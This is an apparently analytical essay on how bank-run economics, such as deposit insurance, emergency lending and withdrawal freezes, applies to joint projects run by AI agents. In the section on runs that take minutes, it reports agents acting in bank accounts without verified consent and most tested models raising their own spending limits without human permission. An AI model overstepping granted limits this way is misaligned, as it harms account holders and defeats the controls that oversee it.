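CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It models this on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides coverage for nuclear accidents into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, with the government as the backstop. Trout and colleagues also support a government layer for AI, along with a mutual insurer owned by AI developers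 and bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs.

The argument for public cover is that a government can raise the money through taxes after a common failure, whereas a private pool would have to hold 4,200 in advance for a failure that might never happen. A government promise made in advance may also stop insurers from withdrawing cover after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government intervened.

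However, the nuclear model does not fit AI very well. After an accident at one reactor, the other operators can still pay their share. If a flaw in a shared model made all 100 groups fail, the members who were supposed to fund the second layer would be making claims themselves. The money would have to come from somebody else, perhaps the model developers. CSIS adds that the Price-Anderson Act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. The law would therefore have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Without a clear definition, the parties could spend years in court, as the drug company Merck and its insurers did in a dispute worth about $1.4 billion over a 2017 cyberattack.

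Some experts doubt that public cover is necessary. CSIS reports that the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider fears about insuring AI exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government would never have to pay and its promise would cost nothing. This overlooks how a promise can change behaviour even if it never pays out, as deposit insurance does with depositors. A government promise could lead insurers to accept more risk or hold less money in reserve. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this kind of effect. They favour the nuclear model, in which the industry pays before the government does and which has earned the government a modest net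 income.

None of these proposals covers exits from joint projects, and they are meant for much larger losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. A hundred failed databases would cause far smaller losses, so the pool would have to find a private reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. A public backstop would matter only if the exits were part of a much larger failure, such as a faulty update that made agents across the economy abandon their work at once.

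## Liquidity support, pauses and limits on leaving

An insurance pool compensates agents after their project has failed. A lender can step in earlier, while the project can still succeed, and will get its money back if the project is sound. In banking, the lender of last resort, usually a central bank, lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. A bank or a joint project can also stop a run by refusing to let people leave or making them wait.

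### Sound but short of cash

The standard advice to lenders of last resort comes from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873). In a panic, the central bank should lend freely to anyone with good security, charge a high interest rate, and let insolvent banks fail. The high rate deters borrowers who could find money elsewhere and encourages the others to repay quickly. The central bank should also announce this policy in advance, because depositors who expect their bank to get a loan have less reason to run.

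The advice depends on distinguishing insolvent banks, which owe more than their assets will ever be worth, from illiquid banks, which have enough assets but cannot turn them into cash in time without selling at a loss.

Rochet and Vives (2004), in *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort*, used the global-games method described earlier to show how a sound bank can need a special lender even when the central bank supplies enough money to the market as a whole. Some economists doubt this, arguing that other banks would lend to any bank worth saving. In Rochet and Vives's model, large uninsured investors withdraw when a bank's condition is below a certain threshold, and the bank has to sell assets cheaply to pay them. That threshold can be higher than the point at which the bank becomes insolvent, so banks between the two points fail even though their assets would have covered their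 debts. A loan that costs less than a forced sale can save them.

The mutual fund in Anand and colleagues' study has such a gap when θ, the measure of how well its investments are doing, is between 0.50 and 0.57. At a θ of 0.55, a run by the thirty active investors leaves each of the twenty passive ones with 0.69. If a lender instead advances the 30 units needed to pay the active investors, at 5 per cent interest, the fund keeps its investments, which pay 55, and repays 31.5. Each passive investor then gets about 1.18. That is more than the 1 an investor gets by leaving, so active investors who know about the loan would stay too. With this loan available, a panic remains possible only when θ is between 0.50 and about 0.515.

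The economic historian Michael Bordo found that Britain's last banking panic happened in 1866, and that emergency lending prevented others in 1878, 1890 and 1914. A private bank can also provide emergency loans. The Suffolk Bank of Boston lent to other banks during the Panic of 1837, and New England suffered less than the rest of the United States. Bordo nevertheless concluded from American and Canadian experience that a public authority should be the lender.

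### A loan of computing credits

For AI agents, the scarce resource may be computing time instead of money. In the shared pool of computing credits described earlier, any firm's agent can reclaim its contribution at any time. Suppose ten firms each put in 10 credits. The pool commits 70 credits to a job that trains a specialised model and keeps 30 free. A customer has agreed to give 100 credits for the finished model, so if the job finishes, the pool will have 130 credits, or 13 per firm. If the pool stops the job early, it recovers only 35 of the 70.

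A rumour spreads that the job has crashed, and six agents ask for their credits. The pool owes them 60 but has only 30 free, so it has to stop the job. After paying the six, it has 5 credits left for the other four.

Now suppose the cloud provider running the job can see that nothing is wrong. It lends the pool 30 credits at 10 per cent interest, secured on the customer's payment. The six agents leave with their credits, the job finishes, and the pool repays 33. The four remaining firms share 67 credits, or 16.75 each, because the leavers gave up their part of the profit. An agent would do better by staying even if all nine others left. Once the agents know the loan is available, the rumour gives them no reason to leave, and the pool may never need to borrow.

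The same loan has very different effects if the model turns out to be worth less:

| The model sells for | Each of the six leavers gets | The lender gets (owed 33) | Each of the four stayers gets | Each would get if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 16.75 | 13 |
| 40 | 10 | 33 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

When the model sells for 40, the pool is insolvent, but the lender still gets all its money back. The loan let six firms leave without a loss at the expense of the four that stayed. Good security protects the lender whether or not the loan helps the project's members, so a lender that cares about them has to examine the job as well as the security.

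The lender will rarely be certain. Suppose that the model will either sell for 100 or prove worthless. The pool can expect to cover its members' 100 credits only if the chance of a sale is at least 70 per cent. A lender charging 10 per cent interest needs a 91 per cent chance of a sale to break even, so it would reject many pools that are worth continuing. At about 43 per cent interest, it would break even at a 70 per cent chance. A higher rate therefore lets a lender support less certain ventures, but above about 43 per cent it could profit by lending to pools that ought to close.

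Other resources can run short in a similar way. If a provider limits how many messages an agent may send, its partners may take its silence for an exit, and temporarily raising the limit would correct the mistake. A client can lend time by extending a deadline. But the lender must be able to supply what is missing. In the financial crises in Argentina, Mexico and South-East Asia, banks had borrowed in foreign currencies, which their own central banks could not create. Similarly, a cloud provider can lend the invoice database computing time, but no lender can supply the records of three firms that have left.

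### Judging a venture in time

The economist Charles Goodhart has called it a myth that a central bank can reliably tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one in the time it has to decide. Faster runs make this harder. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, told Banking Dive in June 2026 that only the Federal Reserve's emergency lending can stop a run on a medium-sized bank, and that the Fed cannot work from a three-month-old financial report. Foster wants banks to use common open-source software that shows regulators, at any hour, which assets a bank could pledge for a loan. Large banks already have such systems internally, but small ones do not.

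A lender to AI agents could ask for something similar before trouble starts: access to the job's logs, a copy of the customer's contract, and a list of who may withdraw what. Much of this would be easier to check than a bank's loans. A program can confirm within seconds that a training job is still running, but it can't confirm that the customer will be satisfied with the result.

It may be better to give this information only to the lender, since a bad reading could itself start a panic if every member saw it.

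### Freezing withdrawals

A bank that cannot borrow can suspend withdrawals. Diamond and Dybvig showed that a credible threat to do so can prevent a run without the bank carrying it out. If the bank in Diamond's example suspends withdrawals after paying 25 depositors, the other 75 get 1.81 each at the later date, no matter how many people were in the queue. A depositor who can wait therefore gains nothing by joining the queue. In the computing pool, a freeze after the third departure would protect the training job, and the seven remaining firms would share 100 credits, or about 14.3 each.

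A limit on withdrawals works only if the bank knows how many people urgently need their money. Suppose the number could be either 25 or 70. Depositors do better by waiting only if no more than 56 people withdraw, so a run can still happen if the bank sets its limit above 56. If it sets the limit below 70, it will sometimes turn away people with urgent needs. Deposit insurance avoids this dilemma in Diamond and Dybvig's model because the tax that funds it adjusts to the number of withdrawals. A computing pool would face the same dilemma if its members sometimes had emergencies.

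A freeze must also be believable. *Bank Runs and Institutions* (Ennis and Keister, 2009) examines what a well-meaning government would do once a run had started. Suppose that all of Diamond's 100 depositors run and the bank has paid 25 of them. On average, only about six of those 25 needed the money, so about 19 people who need it are still waiting. A government that cares about them will probably allow more withdrawals instead of freezing everything. Depositors who expect this leniency know they may gain by joining a run, which can make a run possible. A pool of AI agents could avoid the problem by writing the freeze into software that nobody can override, but then it could not help a member with a real emergency.

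People may also run because they expect a freeze. A firm that might need its credits next week has a reason to reclaim them today if it thinks the pool will close tomorrow. Stock exchanges face this risk with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large fall in prices. China introduced one in January 2016, and regulators withdrew it after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. A common explanation is that traders sold early to avoid being locked in, although prices were also falling for other reasons.

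A notice period is milder because it delays leaving without forbidding it. How long it should last depends on what somebody has to do in the meantime. If it takes ten minutes to test whether the training job has crashed, a ten-minute pause may be enough to end a false alarm. If a client has to decide whether to extend a deadline, the agents may have to wait until the next morning. If nobody learns anything new during the pause, it only postpones the exits. Fu and colleagues' central agreements combined a notice period with a promise to stay, so the results do not show what a notice period would achieve alone.

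### Runs that take minutes

Central bankers now worry that AI agents could leave banks too little time for any of these measures. In a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) raised the possibility that agents will move customers' deposits by themselves when they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble. He said this could produce "runs that unfold in minutes", according to *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026).

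Foster told regulators that Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours if everyone had had a personal agent with standing orders to withdraw their money at the first rumour about their bank. Such orders would also weaken deposit insurance, because the agents would move insured deposits too.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents that show how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's assessment is that widespread use of agents could speed up deposit movements and leave less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended.

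These officials are warning about what could happen, and they say that agents do not yet have much independence in finance. The Bank of England considers their use in the most important financial functions limited. In a survey it published with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

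Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (American Banker), reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will empty people's bank accounts soon. This doesn't contradict the officials, who describe a future risk. But inertia is a weak defence in the long run, because an agent with standing orders acts without its owner having to do anything. The technical hurdles may last longer, because some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts and could keep doing so.

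Those restrictions only work if agents cannot bypass them. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify that the customer had agreed. He called for strict authentication, consent to specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Charles also reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on one company's cryptocurrency wallets without human permission, and a withdrawal limit that an agent could change in this way would not slow a run.

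Agents could also drain banks without any panic. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warns that agents may move households' cash from accounts paying a national average of 0.1 per cent to accounts paying 3 to 5 per cent, according to *“AI代理时代”的银行危机* from the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻. Banks would lose much of the cheap funding they use to make loans. Deposit insurance would not keep these depositors, because they would be leaving for a better rate, not out of fear of losing money. An emergency loan would not solve the problem either, because the deposits would not come back when the emergency ended.

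Joint projects between AI agents can lack the inertia that still protects banks, so a lender that takes an hour to decide may be too late. The members could agree on the terms of a loan before they start and let a program release it when certain tests pass, or they could accept a short pause that gives the lender time to look. Requiring a person to approve every departure would also slow things down, but the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discusses AI's effects on the financial system. Banking Exchange reports Breeden's view that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic. Requiring approval only when several agents try to leave at once may be enough.

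### What the freedom to leave protects

Restrictions on leaving can also do harm, because the threat of departure gives agents a reason to treat their partners well. In 1990 the economist Justin Yifu Lin argued that losing this threat contributed to the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. After the government made membership of the people's communes compulsory, he argued, farmers could no longer leave a collective in which others shirked, so shirking became less risky. Scholars still dispute how much this contributed to the famine.

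In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) based a mathematical model on Lin's idea. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets between 1 and 2, and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors also get nothing. A player who exits gets a small payoff whatever the other does. Over time, players adopt the actions with higher payoffs.

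The option to exit helps cooperation only where something else, such as repeated meetings or known reputations, already makes cooperation possible. If each pair meets only once, everybody ends up exiting. When the same players meet repeatedly or know one another's reputations, exit first replaces defection, because a population of defectors earns nothing and even a tiny payoff for exiting is better. Once the defectors have gone, cooperating earns more than exiting.

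It works less well when players meet only their neighbours in a network. On a simple grid, cooperators, defectors and exiters often coexist in a cycle in which defectors do better than cooperators, exiters better than defectors, and cooperators better than exiters. If the payoff for exiting is above about 0.52, everyone exits. This is another reason to be careful with guarantees that also pay leavers.

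In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022), players can leave for a round and come back. Suppose, for example, three players can each contribute 1 per round. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.4 and divides them equally among those taking part. A player who sits out gets 0.2.

If all three players contribute, each gains 0.4. If one keeps its money, it gains 0.93 and the two contributors lose 0.07 each. As long as the contributors have to keep paying, the defector can exploit them indefinitely. If they can sit out, the defector has nobody left to exploit, and all three get 0.2 because the game needs at least two participants.

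This threat can make cooperation stable. Under the strategies that did best in Chen and colleagues' simulations, everyone responds to a defection by sitting out one round, defecting in the next, and then cooperating again. Over three rounds, starting with the defection, the defector gets 0.93, 0.2 and 0, a total of 1.13, compared with 1.2 for cooperating throughout. If the punishment were only one round of mutual defection, the defector would get 0.93 over two rounds, more than the 0.8 from cooperating. The payoff for sitting out must stay below about 0.27, or defecting would again earn more than cooperating.

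Chen and colleagues let 59,049 strategies compete, and players tended to copy whichever earned more. Players cooperated 93.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the three best families of strategies, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total, cooperation fell to 71.5 per cent. When they also removed close variants, it fell to 40.2 per cent.

Some of this benefit may come from a limit on the players' memory. Each player reacts only to the previous round, so it cannot count two rounds of punishment if it only defects. Sitting out gives it a way to keep track. AI agents with a full record of past rounds could punish a defector for two rounds without leaving, though leaving would still spare them further losses during the punishment.

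In these games, a player who sits out for a round does no lasting damage, and cooperation can resume soon afterwards. In the invoice database project, however, three departures destroy everyone's work, and in the original version the members have no reason to exploit one another. A temporary lock on departures could therefore help them if the only danger is a false rumour.

The lock becomes harmful if an agent stops doing its share but stays in the project. Suppose one agent submits useless records while the other nine have promised to keep paying for a month. The promise prevents the nine from leaving to limit their losses, and so protects the agent that is exploiting them. A safer contract would require each agent to deliver valid records, not just remain a member, and would release the others once an independent check showed that one had failed to deliver. In the computing pool, members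 could accept a short freeze while the lender examines the job, and regain the right to withdraw if the lender finds that the job has failed.

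## What deposit insurance has done to bank runs

Deposit insurance leaves depositors free to withdraw, so its history shows how well a promise of compensation works when people can still leave. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of 160 years of American evidence, reports that banks that failed between 1880 and 1934 lost an average of 14 per cent of their deposits just before failure. Since the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began insuring deposits, the average has been about 2 per cent.

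Insurance probably explains much, but not all, of that fall. Supervisors now usually decide when a failing bank closes, and they can act before a run starts. The comparison also leaves out banks that survived a run. Studies that follow individual depositors through a crisis show the effect of insurance more closely, because they can compare a bank's insured and uninsured customers, who hear much the same news.

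### Insured depositors who ran anyway

In March 2001 the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers without proper security. Depositors then ran on a smaller cooperative bank in the same city, although it had lent almost nothing to the failed bank and had no money in the stock market. The run lasted about three days and stopped by itself. Iyer and Puri (2012), in *Understanding Bank Runs*, used the smaller bank's records to compare depositors above and below the insurance limit of 100,000 rupees, or about $2,500. They counted people as runners if they withdrew more than three quarters of a transaction account or cashed in any part of a term deposit early:

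| Type of account | Insured depositors who ran | Uninsured depositors who ran |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | 266 of 10,575 (2.5%) | 41 of 116 (35%) |
| Term deposit | 229 of 4,271 (5.4%) | 20 of 303 (6.6%) |

The gap in transaction accounts stayed at about 33 percentage points after Iyer and Puri controlled for the age of the account, loans and other differences. The gap in term deposits was small, and it was not statistically significant when they also controlled for where people lived.

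Even so, nearly nine in ten runners were below the limit, because most depositors were. Insured people with more money in the bank were also more likely to run. In transaction accounts, insured runners held an average of 22,904 rupees, compared with 2,752 for those who stayed. The insurance covered their deposits in full but paid out slowly. When an Indian bank approached failure, the central bank froze withdrawals while it decided what to do, and usually let each depositor take out only 1,000 rupees, about $25. An insured depositor with 20,000 rupees in the bank therefore had more reason to spend an afternoon in the queue than one with 500.

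Depositors with ties to the bank were also less likely to run. None of the uninsured depositors whose households had ever borrowed from the bank ran, although there were only 61 of them with term deposits and six with transaction accounts. Households that had already repaid their loans were less likely to run too. People who first borrowed after the crisis had not behaved very differently from other depositors during it. This suggests that the relationship itself mattered, not just the kind of person who takes out a loan, but the statistical evidence for that distinction is weak.

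Acquaintances had the opposite effect. New customers needed an introduction from an existing one, which gave Iyer and Puri a partial map of who knew whom. Depositors were more likely to run once others with the same introducer had done so. When people with the same introducer ran, they stood next to each other in the queue about 35 per cent of the time, compared with a rough estimate of 6 per cent if they had arrived at random.

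The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned insurance at random. People with more than 100,000 rupees had more to lose and may have been better informed, so the effect of insurance was probably smaller than 33 points.

### Money leaving and money arriving

Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, followed every account at an American bank with about $2 billion in assets from 2006 until it failed, some time after the financial crisis. They counted an account as emptied if it lost at least three quarters of its balance and stayed that low for two months. The table shows how much more likely this was for uninsured accounts than for insured ones, in percentage points:

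| Period | Transaction accounts | Term deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, a calm year | 2.5 | No clear difference |
| The year before September 2008 | No clear difference | 4.3 |
| December 2008 to May 2009 | 7 | 8.2 |
| The bank's last year, after a public warning from its regulator | 18 | 14.7 |

Insurance mattered most when the bank was in trouble. Large depositors may differ from small ones in ways other than insurance, but a change in the law helps check for this. On 3 October 2008 the insurance limit rose from $100,000 to $250,000. Martin and colleagues studied accounts with balances between the two limits in the 36 days before and after the change. The probability that a depositor would withdraw everything from such an account fell from 5.1 to 4.7 per cent, and for term deposits alone from 8.1 to 5.1 per cent. The effects were modest, and other emergency measures that autumn may have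 contributed to them.

The FDIC also introduced a temporary, unlimited guarantee for checking accounts that month. In the following winter and spring, customers were nearly 10 percentage points less likely to empty accounts that qualified for it, about the same effect as ordinary insurance had. So an unfamiliar guarantee can work quickly, at least when an established government insurer backs it.

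Depositors with balances above the insurance limit often withdrew their insured money too when they left. They could have withdrawn just enough to get below the limit, but in the bank's last year many closed their accounts or kept less than half the insured amount there. Insuring 80 per cent of a deposit therefore does not guarantee that 80 per cent of the money will stay in the bank.

Meanwhile, the bank replaced about a third of its deposits in its last year, and roughly half of the new deposits came in the last 90 days, when public reports already showed that it had almost no capital. The new deposits came mainly from small financial institutions that had found the bank's high interest rates on internet listing services and kept their deposits just under the insurance limit. Martin and colleagues found a similar shift towards insured deposits at more than 2,000 other banks under regulatory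 orders.

Insurance protected these new depositors as promised, but it also helped to fund a bank that was about to fail. Closing the bank cost the FDIC about 10 per cent of the bank's assets. A guarantor of the invoice database could face the same problem if agents could join a failing project at the last moment, deliver their records and claim on the guarantee as stayers. The guarantor could refuse to cover any agent that joins after the first sign of trouble.

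### March 2023

Insurance covered very little of the money at Silicon Valley Bank. Only about 1 per cent of American banks relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. The bank had also lost heavily on long-term securities as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and colleagues, 2025) cites research that treats the speed of the run as a sign that depositors were surprised, although rates had been rising for a year. On Sunday 12 March the authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed.

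Depositors ran on other banks too. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used the Federal Reserve's confidential records of transfers between banks to identify these runs. It examined the 663 banks that made enough transfers to study and counted a run when a bank's net outflow in a day was more than five standard deviations above normal. Depositors ran on 22 banks, five on Friday 10 March and 19 on the Monday after the guarantee. Some banks had runs on both days.

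A few large depositors were responsible for the runs. On the days they happened, the value of payments leaving these banks roughly tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20 per cent. At Signature, depositors took out $18.6 billion in 1,600 withdrawals, an average of $11.6 million each. Cipriani and colleagues saw almost nothing unusual in the payment system that households mainly use.

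This fits the idea that insurance keeps small depositors in place, but those depositors may also have been slow or unaware. Cipriani and colleagues cannot rule out that households would have run later if the authorities had not stepped in. Monday's runs don't prove that guarantees fail, because the promise covered two banks that had already closed. Large depositors elsewhere had to guess whether the government would do the same for them, and many evidently withdrew their money rather than wait to find out.

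The banks that suffered runs were weaker on average. They had less capital, and 49 per cent of their deposits were uninsured, compared with 39 per cent at the other banks. But these differences predict the runs poorly. Cipriani and colleagues ranked banks by cash, capital, uninsured deposits and losses on securities. Of the 602 banks without a run, 185 were in the worst tenth on at least one measure, while nine of the 22 banks with a run were not in the worst tenth on any measure.

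Depositors ran on 7.6 per cent of banks with publicly traded shares, but only 1.0 per cent of those without. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that public signals such as a falling share price helped depositors to coordinate, much as the newspaper story does in Diamond's example.

Most of the 22 banks survived by borrowing. The typical one lost deposits worth 4.0 per cent of its assets in a week and increased its borrowing by 4.5 per cent. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that the survivors eventually replaced the uninsured deposits they had lost with insured ones, at higher interest rates.

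### Partial, full and voluntary cover

Laboratory experiments can vary the amount of insurance while keeping everything else the same, but their results conflict on whether partial cover is enough. *Voluntary insurance vs. stabilization funds* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Grimalda and Teglio, 2024) reviews the main results. Madiès (2006) tested insurance covering 25 or 75 per cent of deposits and concluded that neither level seemed able to prevent runs. Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009) had people decide one after another and found that even limited insurance made runs less severe.

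The order of decisions may explain part of the disagreement. Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García (2012), in *On the effects of deposit insurance and observability on bank runs*, put three depositors in a line and varied whether they could see what those ahead of them had done. Runs were less common and insurance worked better when people decided in sequence. The effects of full and partial cover did not differ significantly, but a small experiment can miss a real difference.

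In theory, partial cover should make runs less likely without ruling them out, as it does in the database project. A depositor who can see others staying has less need for full cover. This would fit both Madiès's result and the results of sequential experiments, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

Evidence from real banks favours full cover. One example is the American depositors who withdrew their insured money when they left. Another, from Correia and colleagues' review, is Denmark, which insured deposits without limit during the financial crisis and later restored a limit. Smaller banks then lost funding, while the largest benefited.

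Uncertain insurance coverage can be worse than coverage with a known limit. In *Experimental evidence on bank runs under partial deposit insurance*, Peia and Vranceanu gave depositors an insurance fund that was too small to cover everyone, so each person's coverage depended on how many others ran. Runs were frequent, and even more frequent when depositors had only rough information about the fund's size. Members of an underfunded insurance pool for AI agents would be in the same position.

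Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues tested insurance that depositors had to buy. They divided 390 Spanish students into banks of five depositors. Every student had 1,000 tokens on deposit and 200 in cash. After the first of three chances to withdraw, the bank always lost half its money and had an even chance of recovering it at the end. If withdrawals exceeded the bank's cash, it failed and the remaining depositors lost everything. If it survived, deposits could double.

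Before the first decision, students in some groups could spend their 200 tokens on insurance that paid two or three times the premium if the bank failed. Students who bought it tended to leave their deposits in the bank, while those who didn't buy it tended to withdraw heavily. The insurance did not reduce the number of bank failures, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues suggest it may have spread panic among some of the uninsured students.

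Avramopoulos's argument that the mere offer of insurance can make everyone cooperate requires a payout that covers both the premium and the whole loss. In the experiment, the best policy paid 600 tokens on a deposit of 1,000, and no policy returned the premium. The result therefore counts against cheap partial insurance sold to individuals, but it doesn't contradict Avramopoulos's argument about full cover.

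A compulsory fund that locked up 2,000 tokens of deposits once the bank's cash fell below 2,250 did reduce failures. A smaller fund, which locked up 1,000 tokens at a later stage, did not. Restricting exits worked, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, provided the restriction was large enough.

People may also fail to understand the protection they have. In *Preventing (panic) bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2022) offered depositors a way to protect their money that, in theory, left anyone who did not need cash with no reason to withdraw. This option reduced runs but did not end them, and many participants seemed not to realise that they were safe.

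### Most failed banks were already insolvent

The main challenge to the case for a guarantee comes from Correia, Luck and Verner's *Failing Banks* (2025), which uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Failing banks had usually been losing money for years and relying increasingly on expensive borrowing. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, a simple model based on published accounts picked out the failing one 86 per cent of the time before deposit insurance and at least 90 per cent of the time afterwards. If runs struck healthy banks at random, nobody could have predicted failures so well.

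However, a weak bank may still be solvent, and in Goldstein and Pauzner's theory, depositors run on weak banks that would otherwise have survived. To distinguish these banks from insolvent ones, Correia and colleagues looked at how much the official in charge of each failed bank recovered from its assets. Suppose a bank owed 100 and the official collected 75. If closing the bank destroyed no value, its assets had been worth 75. If closing it destroyed a fifth of their value, they had been worth about 94, still not enough to pay everyone.

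In bank failures from 1865 to 1934, recoveries averaged 75 per cent of what the banks owed, and 72 per cent where a run had come first. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks account for 8 per cent of failures before deposit insurance if closing a bank destroyed none of its value, and 22 per cent if it destroyed a fifth. Government examiners at the time blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of over 2,000 failures.

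A guarantee that prevented every run would therefore have saved between 8 and 22 of every 100 banks that failed. Most of the rest would still have failed, but later, and the guarantor would have paid their depositors. If the same shares applied to 100 failed database projects, the guarantee would rescue 8 to 22 of them, for a joint gain of 240 to 660. If it also kept seven agents in each of the other projects until the end, the guarantor would owe those agents a total of between about 3,300 and 3,900. These payments would shift existing losses from the firms to the guarantor, but somebody would have to fund the payments, and the agents would waste more work on projects that could not succeed.

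These shares cover only failures, but panics also do harm in other ways. Correia and colleagues found more than 4,000 runs in newspapers from 1863 to 1934. Some were on strong banks, which rarely failed as a result. These banks borrowed from other banks, raised new capital, made a show of delivering cash or suspended withdrawals. A run can still hurt a bank that survives it. Six months after the run in Gujarat, only 10 per cent of the depositors who had withdrawn had restored their old balances. A study of Greek depositors in the same review attributes about a third of withdrawals to what depositors expected others to do, and the rest to worsening conditions.

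The Great Depression may also be an exception. More banks failed at its height than one would have predicted from their financial accounts. Correia and colleagues consider this consistent with contagion.

The historical shares may not apply to AI agents' projects. Sound banks survived runs because they could borrow from other banks and, as a last resort, close temporarily. If database projects have no lender and cannot delay departures, panic could destroy a larger share of the sound ones than it did of sound banks. It would still be unwise to guarantee a project without first checking whether it is worth finishing.

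### What carries over to AI agents

The lesson about credibility applies most directly to AI agents. Before they decide whether to stay, agents and their principals need to know which projects the guarantee covers and where the money will come from. Rescuing one project after it collapses may do little to keep agents in the next. Large depositors were still pulling money out of other banks on the Monday after Silicon Valley Bank's customers were rescued. A new guarantor would also lack the FDIC's track record, so it might have to place the money with a third party, where every firm can see it.

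Coverage limits need more care than in banking, because an agent often cannot leave with only part of its stake. Suppose the guarantor of the database project pays each stayer up to slightly more than 6 if the project fails, but some of the ten firms stand to lose 12. The firms that stand to lose 6 will stay whatever the others do. If four firms have the larger loss, the project needs two of them to stay. If each of the four treats every number of stayers among the other three as equally likely, it sees a 75 per cent chance of success and stays. If five firms have the larger loss, the project needs three of them, and the same reasoning gives a 60 per cent chance, below the two thirds they require to stay. All five leave, and the guarantor owes the other five about 30. A limit that fully protects half the members can therefore fail to save the project if the other half have more at stake.

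The Indian and American cases also differ in how soon depositors could expect their money. When an American bank closes on a Friday, insured customers can use their money by Monday. The Indian depositors faced frozen accounts and a slow claims process. A delay would make a promise worth less to AI agents, just as doubt about the guarantor does. A program could pay within minutes of a project's failure, but the guarantor would then have little time to check the claims.

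Repeated business is roughly equivalent to the ties between depositors and banks. A firm that expects to need the same partners or cloud provider next year has a reason to keep its agent in the project, just as worry about the next loan may have given a borrower in Gujarat a reason to stay with the bank. Firms in a group that meets only once don't have this reason to stay.

Human inertia is the part of the banking record least likely to carry over to AI agents. In Gujarat, 97 per cent of people with transaction accounts did not run. Correia and colleagues think that many depositors are "sleepy", because otherwise they would have left failing banks long before the end. Sleepy depositors also protect sound banks. If a bank holds 20 in cash against deposits of 100, and the owners of 80 never react to news, it can pay everyone else. AI agents that check a project's records every minute would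 not provide this protection. They might abandon hopeless projects sooner, which would be an improvement, but a guarantee would have to give sound projects the protection that inattention now gives sound banks.

Attentive agents could read the terms of a guarantee more carefully than people do. Participants in Kiss and colleagues' later experiment withdrew their money even though they were protected, and an agent that worked out its payoffs correctly would have left its money in. But knowing the payoffs may not be enough, since most of the language models that worked them out in Huynh and colleagues' game hardly changed how they played.

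## Moral hazard: whether protected agents take less care

An agent that stays in a project because of a guarantee may take less care, since the guarantor bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A firm that would lose 6 if the invoice database failed has reason to ask who its partners are, test the records they submit, and recall its agent if the records look wrong. If a guarantor would repay the 6, these precautions cost the firm money and save it very little. The guarantee could then keep agents in projects with worse partners, and more projects would fail.

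Organisers of bad ventures may seek out protected partners. The financial blogger dsquared points to the American savings and loan crisis, when brokers split large deposits into pieces small enough to be fully insured and spread them across many institutions. Bad and fraudulent institutions came to depend on this money, because it went to whichever institution paid slightly more interest, however risky it was. The organiser of a weak project between AI agents could likewise recruit firms by pointing out that they cannot lose.

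### A guarantee as a put option

*An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) values deposit insurance as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, its owners can in effect hand the assets to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full and bears the shortfall. The owners keep any surplus.

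Suppose a bank owes its insured depositors 100 and has assets of 105. If it holds safe loans that will still be worth 105 in a year, the owners end up with 5. If it switches to loans that are equally likely to be worth 125 or 85, its assets are still worth 105 on average. But the owners now keep 25 in the good case, while in the bad case they lose only their 5 and the insurer pays the remaining 15. The owners' average payoff rises from 5 to 12.5, and the insurer's expected cost rises from 0 to 7.5.

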